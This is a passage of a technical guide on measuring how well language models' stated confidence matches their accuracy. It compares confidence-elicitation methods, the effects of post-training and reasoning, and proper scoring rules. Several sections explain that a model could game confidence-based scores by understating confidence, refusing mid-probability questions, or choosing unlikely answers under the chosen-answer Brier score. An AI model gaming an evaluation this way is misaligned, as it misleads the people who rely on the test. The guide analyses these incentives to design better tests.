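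*Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) avoids the misleading wording by removing details from the medical question instead of changing the right answer. The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to find the details needed to answer each question, then tested complete and incomplete versions with and without an option to abstain. "Insufficient information" can then be true, but someone has to check that the shortened question is unanswerable.

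Questions from unfamiliar domains can have a right answer and still lead models to make errors. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,064 short-answer questions about local culture in 11 language groups, which native speakers wrote from local sources instead of translating English questions. Most of the models tested got only 20% to 50% of answers right when their confidence was above 90%.

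ECE was 34 points for GPT-5.2, 39 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 68 for Qwen3-Next. Gemini got 67.9% of the questions right in the main test, and at that accuracy even complete certainty in every answer would have made it overconfident by only 32 points. So either its accuracy was lower when the researchers measured calibration, or it was underconfident on some answers.

MSQA isn't a random sample either. Chen and colleagues tried each question five times on GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao. If the models answered a question correctly in more than three runs, reviewers looked at it again and could revise or replace it. The models' overconfidence on MSQA may therefore be partly due to selection. A tester could use the same kinds of local sources but keep a random sample of the questions, including those that are easy for the pilot models. Adding answer options would make the questions multiple-choice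 but also let the model guess, so the tester would need to pilot them again in that form.

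## Obtaining a confidence for each answer

After choosing the items, the tester can get a confidence for each answer in five common ways. These methods can give very different numbers for the same answer, so whether an error counts as confidently wrong can depend on the method.

### Five methods on one item

Suppose a model answers A to the question "Which country has the most time zones, counting overseas territories: (A) Russia, (B) France, (C) the United States, (D) China?" The correct answer is B, because France has territories around the world. The numbers for this item are invented.

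The first method uses *letter probabilities*. A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and at each step it computes a probability for every token it could write next. The tester asks for the letter alone and reads off the probabilities of the four letters. Suppose they are 0.54, 0.18, 0.06 and 0.02. They add up to only 0.80, because the model gives the other 0.20 to words such as "The". The tester divides by the total:

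$$c = \frac{p(\text{A})}{p(\text{A})+p(\text{B})+p(\text{C})+p(\text{D})} = \frac{0.54}{0.80} = 67.5\%.$$

Some papers skip this division, which can change the result a lot. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, calculated ECE with and without it for 125 combinations of model, question set and prompt. The two values differed by 15 points on average, and in the most extreme case ECE was 89 points without the division and 7 with it.

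In the second method, *P(True)*, the tester shows the model the question and its proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads off the probability of "True". If the model gives 0.72 to "True" and 0.24 to "False", the confidence is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.24), or 75%. Both of these methods need token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. A tester without them can ask the true-or-false question several times and use the share of "True" replies.

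The third method is to ask the model to state its confidence, which needs only the text of the reply. The model can give a number, as in "A, 90%", or choose from a list of phrases that the tester then converts to numbers. For example, on a scale of seven equally spaced phrases from "very low" to "very high", "high" becomes 83%.

The fourth method is to ask the model for a probability for every option. Suppose it gives 70% to Russia, 25% to France, 10% to the United States and 5% to China. These add up to 110%, so the tester divides each probability by 1.10, which gives 64% for Russia. This method also shows which option the model considers second best.

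The fifth is *agreement*. The tester asks the same question in $M$ separate conversations and calculates the share of answers that match the original one:

$$c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_m = \hat{y}].$$

If eight of ten new answers are Russia and two are France, the confidence is 80%. When the model answers directly, agreement estimates the letter probability, but with ten samples the standard error is about 15 points. Agreement also depends on *temperature*, which controls how much the model's answers vary. The model in the example would choose Russia 67.5% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 89% of the time at 0.5. At 0, it would nearly always give the same answer.

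| Method | Confidence in Russia | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter probabilities | 67.5% | Token probabilities | Post-training and reasoning can push them close to 100% |
| P(True) | 75% | Token probabilities or repeated questions | Depends heavily on the prompt and on who appears to have given the answer |
| Stated confidence | 90% | Text only | Often stays high whether or not the answer is right |
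| Probability for every option | 64% | Text only | May not add up to 100% |
| Agreement | 80% | Several replies per item | Misses errors that the model repeats |

With a threshold of 90%, this answer counts as confidently wrong only if the tester uses stated confidence rather than one of the other four methods.

### How post-training changed the choice of method

Letter probabilities once looked like a good general way to obtain a confidence. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). When the models saw lettered options and answered with a letter, the largest ones were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. Calibration usually improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt.

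Calibration got worse when the researchers replaced an option with "none of the above", which even the largest model chose too rarely. If a tester creates errors by replacing correct options this way, some of the resulting overconfidence may come from the model's tendency to avoid "none of the above".

Kadavath and colleagues also introduced P(True). Without examples, it worked less well, and most values were close to 50% whether the answer was right or wrong. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them helped considerably on short-answer questions.

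Most of these results came from base models, which have learned only to predict text. Companies then train their models further to make them useful assistants. This post-training often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies that people prefer. RLHF can concentrate probability on the model's top answer even when the model is often wrong. Kadavath and colleagues found that their RLHF models looked badly miscalibrated, although temperature scaling with a constant of 2.5 largely corrected this on three question sets.

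The problem became widely known with GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that post-training improved the model's factuality, but *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites it for the finding that post-training harms calibration even when accuracy improves. Letter probabilities can still be informative. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), answers to which GPT-4 gave a probability of about 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with only 55% for GPT-3.5.

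Later studies compared models at different stages of training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model. The base version and one trained to imitate example replies were better calibrated than the third, which was also trained on people's preferences between replies.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of six open-weight models on MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects. Post-training raised average accuracy from 68% to 72%, but ECE over all four options rose from 6 to 19 points. Putting the questions in the usual chat format added nearly 3 more points.

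### From probabilities to stated numbers

If post-training distorts token probabilities, the tester might do better by asking the model how sure it is. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested this on five post-trained models, using questions without answer options. Since token probabilities weren't available for most of the models, the researchers estimated them from ten sampled answers, so they were comparing stated confidence with agreement among the samples. The table shows ECE for GPT-4.

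| Question set | Agreement over ten samples | One answer with stated confidence | Four guesses, each with a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA: trivia | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| SciQ: science | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| TruthfulQA: common misconceptions | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

Asking for four guesses helped most on the two harder sets. The researchers compare this to experiments by Koriat and colleagues, in which people became less overconfident when they considered alternatives. The result is also some evidence for asking for a probability for every option on a multiple-choice item, although the models in this study had to come up with the alternatives themselves. Stated confidence was not always better than agreement. For Claude 1, ECE on SciQ was 0.216 with agreement and 0.265 with a single stated confidence.

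Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) got less favourable results in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, where they asked five models to state their confidence on eight question sets, including arithmetic, law and ethics. Most of the stated confidences were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of 5. GPT-4 did best, but its ECE averaged 18 points.

They also measured discrimination using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. GPT-4 averaged 0.627, not far above the 0.5 expected from random confidences.

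A low ECE can be misleading. In one of their results, GPT-4 reasoned before answering a set of school mathematics problems, got 93.6% right and stated 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was only 0.064, but its stated confidence didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and all its wrong answers were confidently wrong.

In this study, agreement between sampled answers separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did. For GPT-3.5, average AUROC rose from 0.564 with a single stated confidence after reasoning to 0.730 with agreement across five samples. The gain was much larger on mathematics (0.548 to 0.927) than on professional law (0.522 to 0.656).

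### Stated confidence in newer models

Some newer models do much better. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 TriviaQA questions without answer options. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 and an ECE of 3 points for DeepSeek, and an AUROC of 0.937 and an ECE of 5 points for Sonnet. These results are encouraging but uncertain, because DeepSeek made only nine errors and Sonnet eight.

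Stated confidence also depended on when the researchers asked for it. When DeepSeek gave its confidence together with its answer, it looked well calibrated, with stated confidence close to its accuracy of 90.9%. When the researchers asked in a second request how likely the same answer was to be correct, its mean confidence fell to 77.6%, which made it look underconfident by 13 points.

Meyer and colleagues then reworded the second request while keeping the answers fixed. One version asked for the probability that the answer was *wrong*, which they subtracted from 100%. Across both models and both rewordings, the wording alone moved the confidence in 4% to 9% of the answers across an 80% threshold.

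Small models are far more overconfident on hard questions. Karmakar and Chatterjee tested five post-trained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. They used 500 questions with each of several prompts. Every model's mean stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above its accuracy.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | ECE from letter probabilities | ECE from stated confidence |
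|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 4.0 billion | 15.7% | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.6 billion | 25.9% | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 29.4% | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 billion | 22.7% | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.2 billion | 27.5% | 0.125 | 0.707 |

Gemma got about 16% of the questions right while stating a mean confidence of about 94%. Mistral's letter probabilities were much closer to its accuracy than its stated confidence was, which is the reverse of what Tian and colleagues found. On easier question sets, neither method was consistently better. The Gemma and Mistral results come from small models on very hard questions, so larger models would need to be tested separately.

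Some replies also had no readable confidence. With one version of the prompt, Mistral gave a readable number in only 0.2% to 4.6% of its replies on three of the five question sets, though it often did so reliably with other versions. An average over all the prompts would hide this failure, and the excluded replies could contain confident errors.

### Whose answer the model is judging

A model can also report different confidence in the same answer depending on who appears to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question and an answer, then asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The answer appeared either in the model's own earlier reply or in the user's message. The table shows how many percentage points higher mean confidence was when the answer appeared to be the model's own.

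| Method | Six open-weight models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| Verbal category | 26.8 | 22.2 |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 26%" is the average for verbal categories. Individual models ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B with percentages to 46 points for Qwen3 30B with verbal categories.

The researchers asked for the model's confidence in each of the four options separately. Since exactly one option is correct, the four confidences should add up to 100%. Their sum ranged from about 198% to 315%, depending on the method, when the answers appeared to be the model's own, and from about 135% to 243% when they appeared to be the user's. A tester who wants a probability for every option should ask for all of them in one reply, where the model can compare them.

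This design also means that the "own" answers included options the model would never have chosen, so the averages may not show how much the effect changes confidence in answers the model actually gives. A second experiment, on school mathematics problems, comes closer to that situation. Models were 10 to 20 points more confident in their own answers, depending on the method, when those answers were presented as theirs.

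Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking for confidence, which improved calibration in nearly all their comparisons. But this lowers confidence overall, so it can reduce the count of confidently wrong answers. A count of zero obtained this way doesn't show how often users will see confidently wrong answers in an ordinary chat.

### Why reasoning distorts token probabilities

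Many current models reason at length before they answer. If option A is Russia and the reasoning ends with "so the answer must be Russia", the next letter is almost certain to be A. The probability of A then mostly measures how clearly the reasoning points to A, rather than whether the reasoning is right.

The probability the tester wants is an average over all the reasoning the model could have produced. If $q$ is the question and $r$ is one possible piece of reasoning, then

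$$P(\text{A} \mid q) = \sum_r P(r \mid q)\,P(\text{A} \mid q, r).$$

Suppose the model's reasoning leads to Russia in eight of ten runs and to France in the other two, and the letter it chooses has a probability of 0.99 in every run. The probability of Russia, averaged over the ten runs, is about 0.79. A tester who looks at only one run will see 0.99, whichever country the model chose.

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) tested this explanation by replacing a model's reasoning with reasoning for the opposite answer. The model switched to the opposite answer and still gave it a probability extremely close to 1. Michael and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to compare token probabilities with stated confidence.

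Agreement between sampled answers is less affected by this problem, because each sample contains new reasoning. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) compared agreement with token probabilities in models that answer questions about images. Reasoning usually made token probabilities less well calibrated, but it improved the calibration of agreement in all 16 comparisons. Token probabilities had the lowest ECE in 13 of 16 cases without reasoning, and agreement had the lowest in 13 of 16 cases with it.

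*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that longer reasoning made models more confident in their wrong answers on questions they missed at every reasoning setting. From the lowest to the highest setting, ECE rose by 7 points for OpenAI's o3-mini and by 2 points for Claude. So a test result at one setting may not hold for the same model at another.

### Errors that a model repeats

Agreement measures how consistently a model gives an answer, and a model can be consistently wrong. If it wrongly learned that Russia has the most time zones, it may answer Russia in ten out of ten conversations. For this reason, MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* describes agreement as a measure of self-confidence.

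Meyer and colleagues took three extra samples for each question. In four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, all three samples repeated the wrong answer, so agreement gave those errors 100% confidence. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Sonnet, lower than stated confidence for both models. Xiong and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-3.5. The newer models' stated confidence may be better, but the studies also used different questions and numbers of samples.

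One way to obtain a confidence is to train a model to predict whether it will answer a question correctly. Kadavath and colleagues did this with trivia questions. The predictions were well calibrated on new trivia questions but often poorly calibrated on other tasks, such as arithmetic and programming.

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open-weight models this way on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic, then tested them on topics left out of the training. Before answering each question, the model had to predict the probability it would give to the correct option. The correlation between the predicted and actual probabilities was 0.04 before training and 0.73 afterward. Some of the gain could come from a change of method, because the researchers took the predictions from the models' stated numbers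 before training and from an added output layer afterward.

They then compared the predictions with the model's consistency, defined as

$$1 - \frac{H}{\log M},$$

where $M$ is now the number of options and $H$ is the entropy of the letter probabilities, a measure of how widely they are spread. Consistency is 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. Suppose a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three. The correct option has a probability of 0.01, but consistency is 0.88.

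Predictions tracked accuracy on new arithmetic questions, which closely resembled the training questions, but they tracked consistency more closely than accuracy on new medical and scientific topics. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model greatly overestimated its chances of being correct on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. Predictions from models trained on arithmetic also tracked consistency on science and medical questions.

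Yax and colleagues suggest that models may be unable to detect such errors on their own, because a firmly held false belief can produce the same internal signal as a true one. Their experiment covered only small models answering without reasoning, so larger models might do better. Still, the result gives testers a reason to include topics unlikely to resemble a model's calibration training, because good calibration on familiar questions may not carry over.

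### What to record when only an API is available

The API (application programming interface) through which a tester's program sends prompts to a model and receives replies often doesn't return token probabilities. For a multiple-choice test, a reasonable main method is to ask for the answer and a probability for every option in the same reply. This requires only text, gives a confidence for every item and makes the model consider the alternatives. If the test is meant to measure the confidence users will see, the tester should instead ask the way the product does.

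As with the threshold, the tester should fix the main method before seeing any results. For each item, they should record:

- the exact model version, the date, the temperature if the API allows one, and the reasoning setting
- the full prompt, including whether it asked for confidence with the answer or afterward
- the complete reply, even if it has no readable answer or confidence
- the probabilities as the model gave them, their total and the rescaled values
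- at least five more answers to the same item, each from a new conversation.

Saving complete replies lets researchers correct scoring mistakes later. Karmakar and Chatterjee showed this with a scoring program that read only the first character of each reply. When the models reasoned before answering, their replies often began with words such as "The" or "Let", and measured accuracy fell from 80% to 14%. Searching the same replies for the final answer raised measured accuracy to 76%.

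Five extra samples are a compromise between precision and computation. Xiong and colleagues found that more samples helped, but with diminishing returns. With five samples, agreement can only be a multiple of 20%, so an answer reaches a 90% threshold only if all five match it.

The tester can then compare the two methods on the wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 40 of 200 items wrong, with these results:

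| Wrong answers | All five samples agree | At least one sample differs |
|---|---|---|
| Reported probability 90% or above | 10 | 14 |
| Reported probability below 90% | 4 | 12 |

The model has 24 confidently wrong answers by reported probability and 14 by agreement. In the 14 errors at the top right, the model reported high confidence although its answers varied, which suggests that the reported probability did not reflect all of its uncertainty. The 10 at the top left look like firm false beliefs, which neither method detected. In the 4 at the bottom left, the model reported lower confidence although its answers agreed, so only the reported probability indicated a possible error.

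If one method gives zero confidently wrong answers and the other doesn't, the zero depends on the method, and the tester should report both counts. Zeros from both methods are stronger evidence than a zero from one, but they aren't independent, because the same belief influences both the reported probability and the repeated answers.

Reporting the methods separately is better than averaging them. Xiong and colleagues got better results by combining stated confidence with agreement, but Meyer and colleagues found no reliable benefit from a simple average.

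The tester can also check whether the prompt's wording affects the result by taking a random sample of answers and asking the model for the probability that each is wrong, instead of right. If many answers move across the confidence threshold, the count of confidently wrong answers depends too much on the wording to support a conclusion about the model.

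## Scoring confidence with proper scoring rules

Once every answer has a confidence, the tester can calculate a score from all the answers instead of counting only the errors above a threshold. The score should be best when the model reports the probability it actually holds, because otherwise the model can improve its score by misreporting. The Brier score and the logarithmic score have this property, but the count of confidently wrong answers doesn't, so a badly overconfident model can get the best possible count, zero.

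### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Glenn Brier proposed his score in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - o_i)^2,$$

where $c_i$ is the confidence in the chosen answer and $o_i$ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer at 90% confidence contributes $(0.9-1)^2 = 0.01$, and a wrong one contributes $0.9^2 = 0.81$. Lower scores are better.

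The logarithmic score, or log score, uses the probability that the model gave to what actually happened:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[o_i \ln c_i + (1-o_i)\ln(1-c_i)\big].$$

At 90% confidence, a right answer contributes 0.11 and a wrong one contributes 2.30.

If the model gave a probability $p_k$ for every option, the tester can score the whole distribution. For one item, with $o_k$ equal to 1 for the keyed option and 0 for the others, the scores are

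$$B_{\text{full}} = \sum_k (p_k - o_k)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad L_{\text{full}} = -\ln p_{\text{key}}.$$

This version of the Brier score runs from 0 to 2, so readers can't compare it directly with the version for the chosen answer.

The time zone question shows the difference. After rescaling, the model gave 64% to Russia, 23% to France, 9% to the United States and 5% to China, and the correct answer was France. Suppose another model also gave 64% to Russia but gave 12% to each of the other three. Both models get a Brier score of about 0.40 on the chosen answer alone. Over all four options, the first gets 1.01 and the second gets 1.21, because the first put more probability on France.

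Testers often have only the chosen answer and its confidence. For that reason, *WorldReasoner* (2026), a forecasting test, scores multiple-choice questions using only the confidence in the chosen answer and whether that answer is right. It calls the result a "reduced multiclass scoring rule".

### Why an honest report scores best

Suppose a model holds a probability $b$ that its answer is right and reports a confidence of $c$. By its own estimate, it will score $(1-c)^2$ with probability $b$ and $c^2$ with probability $1-b$. Its expected Brier score is therefore

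$$b(1-c)^2 + (1-b)c^2 = (c-b)^2 + b(1-b).$$

The term $b(1-b)$ doesn't depend on the report, and $(c-b)^2$ is zero when $c = b$ and positive otherwise. Any report other than $b$ therefore makes the expected score worse, so the Brier score is *strictly proper*. The log score is also strictly proper. The slope of its expected value is $-b/c + (1-b)/(1-c)$, which is negative when $c$ is below $b$, zero when they are equal and positive when $c$ is above $b$, so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, at $c = b$.

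Some reasonable-looking scores fail this test. Suppose the tester averaged the gaps between confidence and outcome without squaring them. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the expected score would be 0.42 if the model reported 70% confidence and 0.30 if it reported 100%. Since lower scores are better, this method would reward the model for exaggerating its confidence.

A model can lower its expected count of confidently wrong answers by understating its confidence. If the model believes its answer is correct with probability $b$, the item adds $1-b$ to the expected count when the model reports a confidence at or above the threshold $t$, and nothing when it reports less. At a 90% threshold, even a model that is 99.9% sure can lower its expected count by reporting 89%, and reporting 89% for every answer guarantees a count of zero.

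Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that developers use test scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms. A developer who chose between versions of a model by counting confidently wrong answers would tend to end up with one that rarely reports high confidence, even if the model isn't trying to minimise any score during the test.

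### Three models with the same count

Suppose three models answer the same 100 items, and the tester counts wrong answers with a confidence of 90% or more.

| Model | Reported confidence | Right answers | Confidently wrong | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% on 60 items, 50% on 40 | 60 of 60, 20 of 40 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.289 |
| B | 85% on all 100 | 80 | 0 | 0.163 | 0.509 |
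| C | 85% on all 100 | 50 | 0 | 0.373 | 1.030 |

Model C's Brier score is the average of 0.0225 for each of its 50 right answers and 0.7225 for each of its 50 wrong ones. If it had reported 50% for every answer, its Brier score would have been 0.25 and its log score 0.693. Its reported confidence therefore scored worse than a constant 50%, which gives no information about which answers are right, even though Model C had as few confidently wrong answers as Model A.

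### Splitting the Brier score

A single number doesn't show why Model C did worse than Model B. In 1973, Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts that help to explain such differences. The tester groups answers with the same confidence and calculates

$$B = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_g n_g(c_g - a_g)^2}_{\text{calibration}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_g n_g(a_g - a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

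Group $g$ has $n_g$ answers with confidence $c_g$ and accuracy $a_g$, and $a$ is the accuracy over all items. The calibration term, which many papers call reliability, measures how far confidence is from accuracy, so lower is better. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between the groups, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy and is largest when the model gets half the items right.

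*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) sets out the two steps that give the formula. First, within each group, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome is the squared gap $(c_g - a_g)^2$ plus the variance of the outcomes, $a_g(1-a_g)$. Second, the average of those variances over the groups is the variance of all the outcomes, $a(1-a)$, minus the variance between groups, which is resolution.

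| Model | Calibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0002 | 0.0600 | 0.1600 | 0.1002 |
| B | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.1600 | 0.1625 |
| C | 0.1225 | 0 | 0.2500 | 0.3725 |

Models A and B got the same number of items right and were both fairly well calibrated. Almost all of A's advantage comes from resolution, because its confidence separated 60 answers that were all right from 40 that were right only about half the time. B reported the same confidence every time, so its resolution is zero.

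C's Brier score is 0.21 worse than B's. Overconfidence accounts for 0.12 of that and lower accuracy for the other 0.09. If each model had reported its own accuracy as its confidence on every item, both would have been perfectly calibrated, but B would have scored 0.16 and C 0.25. So a better Brier score doesn't necessarily mean better calibration.

*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) lists comparing Brier scores across different populations or contexts among the common mistakes in medical research. In one simulated task, predictions that exactly matched each patient's true risk had a median score of 0.168. In another task, where outcomes were easier to predict, predictions that were 10 percentage points too high had a median score of 0.064. Lower Brier scores are better, so comparing scores across the two tasks would favor the biased predictions.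 Hoessly therefore recommends comparing Brier scores only within the same population and context, which for language models means on the same questions.

The same mistake is easy to make with the mathematics result from Xiong and colleagues, where GPT-4 got 93.6% of the problems right and stated 100% confidence every time. Its Brier score would be 0.064, which looks better than Model A's 0.100, but about 0.060 of GPT-4's score is uncertainty, 0.004 is miscalibration and resolution is zero.

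Murphy's formula is exact only when all the answers in a group have the same confidence. With wider groups, such as 80–90%, the three terms don't quite add up to the Brier score. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), which used ten groups, the mismatch for stated confidence was between 0.003 and 0.006, which would matter when two models' scores are close. The study compared stated confidence with a probe, a small program that estimates the chance of a right answer from a model's internal activity. For both models, stated confidence had a large calibration error and low resolution, while the probe had a calibration error close to zero and higher resolution. The models' internal activity therefore contained information about likely errors that their stated confidence did not reflect.

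*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that every strictly proper score, including the log score, can also be split into uncertainty, resolution and calibration, although the formulas differ between scores.

### When the model also chooses the answer

The proof above treats the answer as fixed and covers only the confidence. A model also chooses the answer, and the Brier score for the chosen answer can reward it for choosing one that it rates as unlikely to be right. An honest report has an expected score of $b(1-b)$, which is lowest, and so best, when $b$ is close to 0 or 1. Suppose a model gives option A a 60% chance of being right and option D a 5% chance. Choosing A and reporting 60% gives an expected score of 0.24, but choosing D and reporting 5% gives 0.0475.

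Models probably don't do this when the prompt asks for the best answer, but the same property distorts comparisons between models that report their confidence honestly. A model that guesses at random among four options and reports 25% has an expected score of 0.1875. A model that can rule out two of the options, guesses between the other two and reports 50% has an expected score of 0.25, which is worse, although it is right twice as often.

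Scoring the full distribution solves this problem. The model that gives all four options equal probability gets 0.75, and the one that has ruled out two options gets 0.50. If only one answer and its confidence $b$ are available, the tester can add 1 to the score of every wrong answer. The expected score for an honest report is then $1-b^2$, which is lowest for the most probable answer. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) uses an equivalent score, derived by treating the reply as a distribution with zero probability on the other answers.

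### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used the Brier score for the chosen answer to compare 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They wrote 200 four-option items and kept them private. There were 50 in each of four categories:

- spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in the bottom
- mathematics in which a small rounding error gives a plausible wrong answer
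- word lookup, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book
- "unknowable" questions, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

Each model answered every item three times and gave a probability from 0 to 100. In the prompt, the researchers explained that 25 meant guessing at random. They also tested one person, who had internet access and one minute per item.

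The table shows seven of the 16 results. The fourth column, $a(1-a)$, is the score for giving that result's overall accuracy, $a$, as the confidence on every item. The last column shows how much better the actual score was, which equals resolution minus the calibration term. Both columns are calculated from the published figures.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score with constant confidence | Improvement |
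|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.079 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.040 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.103 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.062 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.029 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | −0.001 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | −0.120 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is not the best calibrated, and they give that place to Claude Opus 4.6. The Brier scores are poor evidence for this. The two models tie at 0.103, and their scores varied between runs by about 0.012 for Gemini and 0.006 for Opus. The Brier score also combines calibration with accuracy, so a tie between models with different accuracies doesn't mean that they are equally well calibrated. The last column suggests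 that Gemini reached the same score mainly by getting more items right, while Opus gained about twice as much from its confidence.

Their calibration-only measures support the conclusion more strongly. Opus had an ECE of 0.069 and Gemini 0.086, and the gap was wider on a smoothed version of ECE, where Opus had 0.059 and Gemini 0.115. But GPT-5 Standard had the lowest ECE, at 0.067. These differences are small for a set of 200 items, so the data don't clearly settle which model is best calibrated.

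The paper also reports that two models had better Brier scores than the human tester. The difference is only 0.002, and the comparison includes only one person. That person got fewer items right than either model but gained more from confidence ratings than any model in the table.

Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence. A model can do this even when its confidence matches its accuracy, for example if it is right half the time and reports 50%. Claude Opus 4.1 is one of the five, yet its confidence improved its score by 0.029 compared with a constant report. Flash-Lite's result is much clearer evidence of poor confidence estimates. Its score was close to Model C's and far worse than it would have been with constant confidence, and most of its answers had a confidence either near 25% or between 80% and 100%.

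The researchers scored refusals and unreadable replies at the baseline of a random answer with 25% confidence, which has an expected score of 0.1875. An answer with honestly stated confidence has a worse expected score when the model's chance of being right is between 25% and 75%, so a model could improve its score by refusing those questions. Most refusals seem to have had another cause, since many concerned quotations from copyrighted books.

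If nobody could work out the answers to the "unknowable" items, models should get about 25% of them right. ffrench-Constant and colleagues report that the stronger models usually stated 25% confidence but were right far more often. They interpret this as underconfidence, which they consider preferable to overconfidence.

Another explanation is that the options gave some of the answers away. A question writer who knows a kiosk's colour might add three less likely colours, and a model could then pick the most plausible one without knowing anything about the kiosk. The human tester got only 28% of these items right, so any clues weren't obvious to that person. Models might also know which colours are common for kiosks in Madrid. In either case, the items weren't truly unknowable, and 25% was not the right confidence.

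A tester could check for such clues by showing models the options without the question. If they choose the correct answer more than 25% of the time, the options contain clues. With 50 items, a model would need about 19 right answers to be clearly above chance. Asking the same 50 items three times doesn't lower that number by much, because every run contains the same clues. A safer design would use a random number generator to choose the correct option, as in a question about which of four cards a computer has drawn.

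### Penalties for answering below a threshold

When a test allows abstention, the tester can score the decision to answer instead of the reported confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes choosing a threshold $t$ and telling the model that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $b$, the expected score for answering is

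$$b - (1-b)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{b-t}{1-t}.$$

This is positive only when $b$ is greater than $t$, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds the threshold. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. The preprint gives 2 points for 75%, but its own formula gives 3, as does the later version by Kalai and colleagues.

Unlike the count of confidently wrong answers, this score does not reward a model for abstaining when it is nearly certain. A model that always abstains makes no errors but scores zero. A model that answers only when it is at least 95% sure can expect to gain points at all three thresholds.

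The size of the penalty can reverse a comparison. In the study by Kumaran and colleagues, the option to abstain cut GPT-4o's errors from 363 to 134, but also its right answers from 637 to 300.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Points without abstention | Points with abstention |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 637 | 300 |
| 1 | 274 | 166 |
| 3 | −452 | −102 |
| 9 | −2,630 | −906 |

Abstaining lowered GPT-4o's total when the penalty was 0 or 1 and raised it when the penalty was 3 or 9. But the prompt didn't state these penalties, so GPT-4o couldn't adjust to them. Kalai and colleagues therefore recommend stating the scoring rule in the prompt, which they call an *open rubric*.

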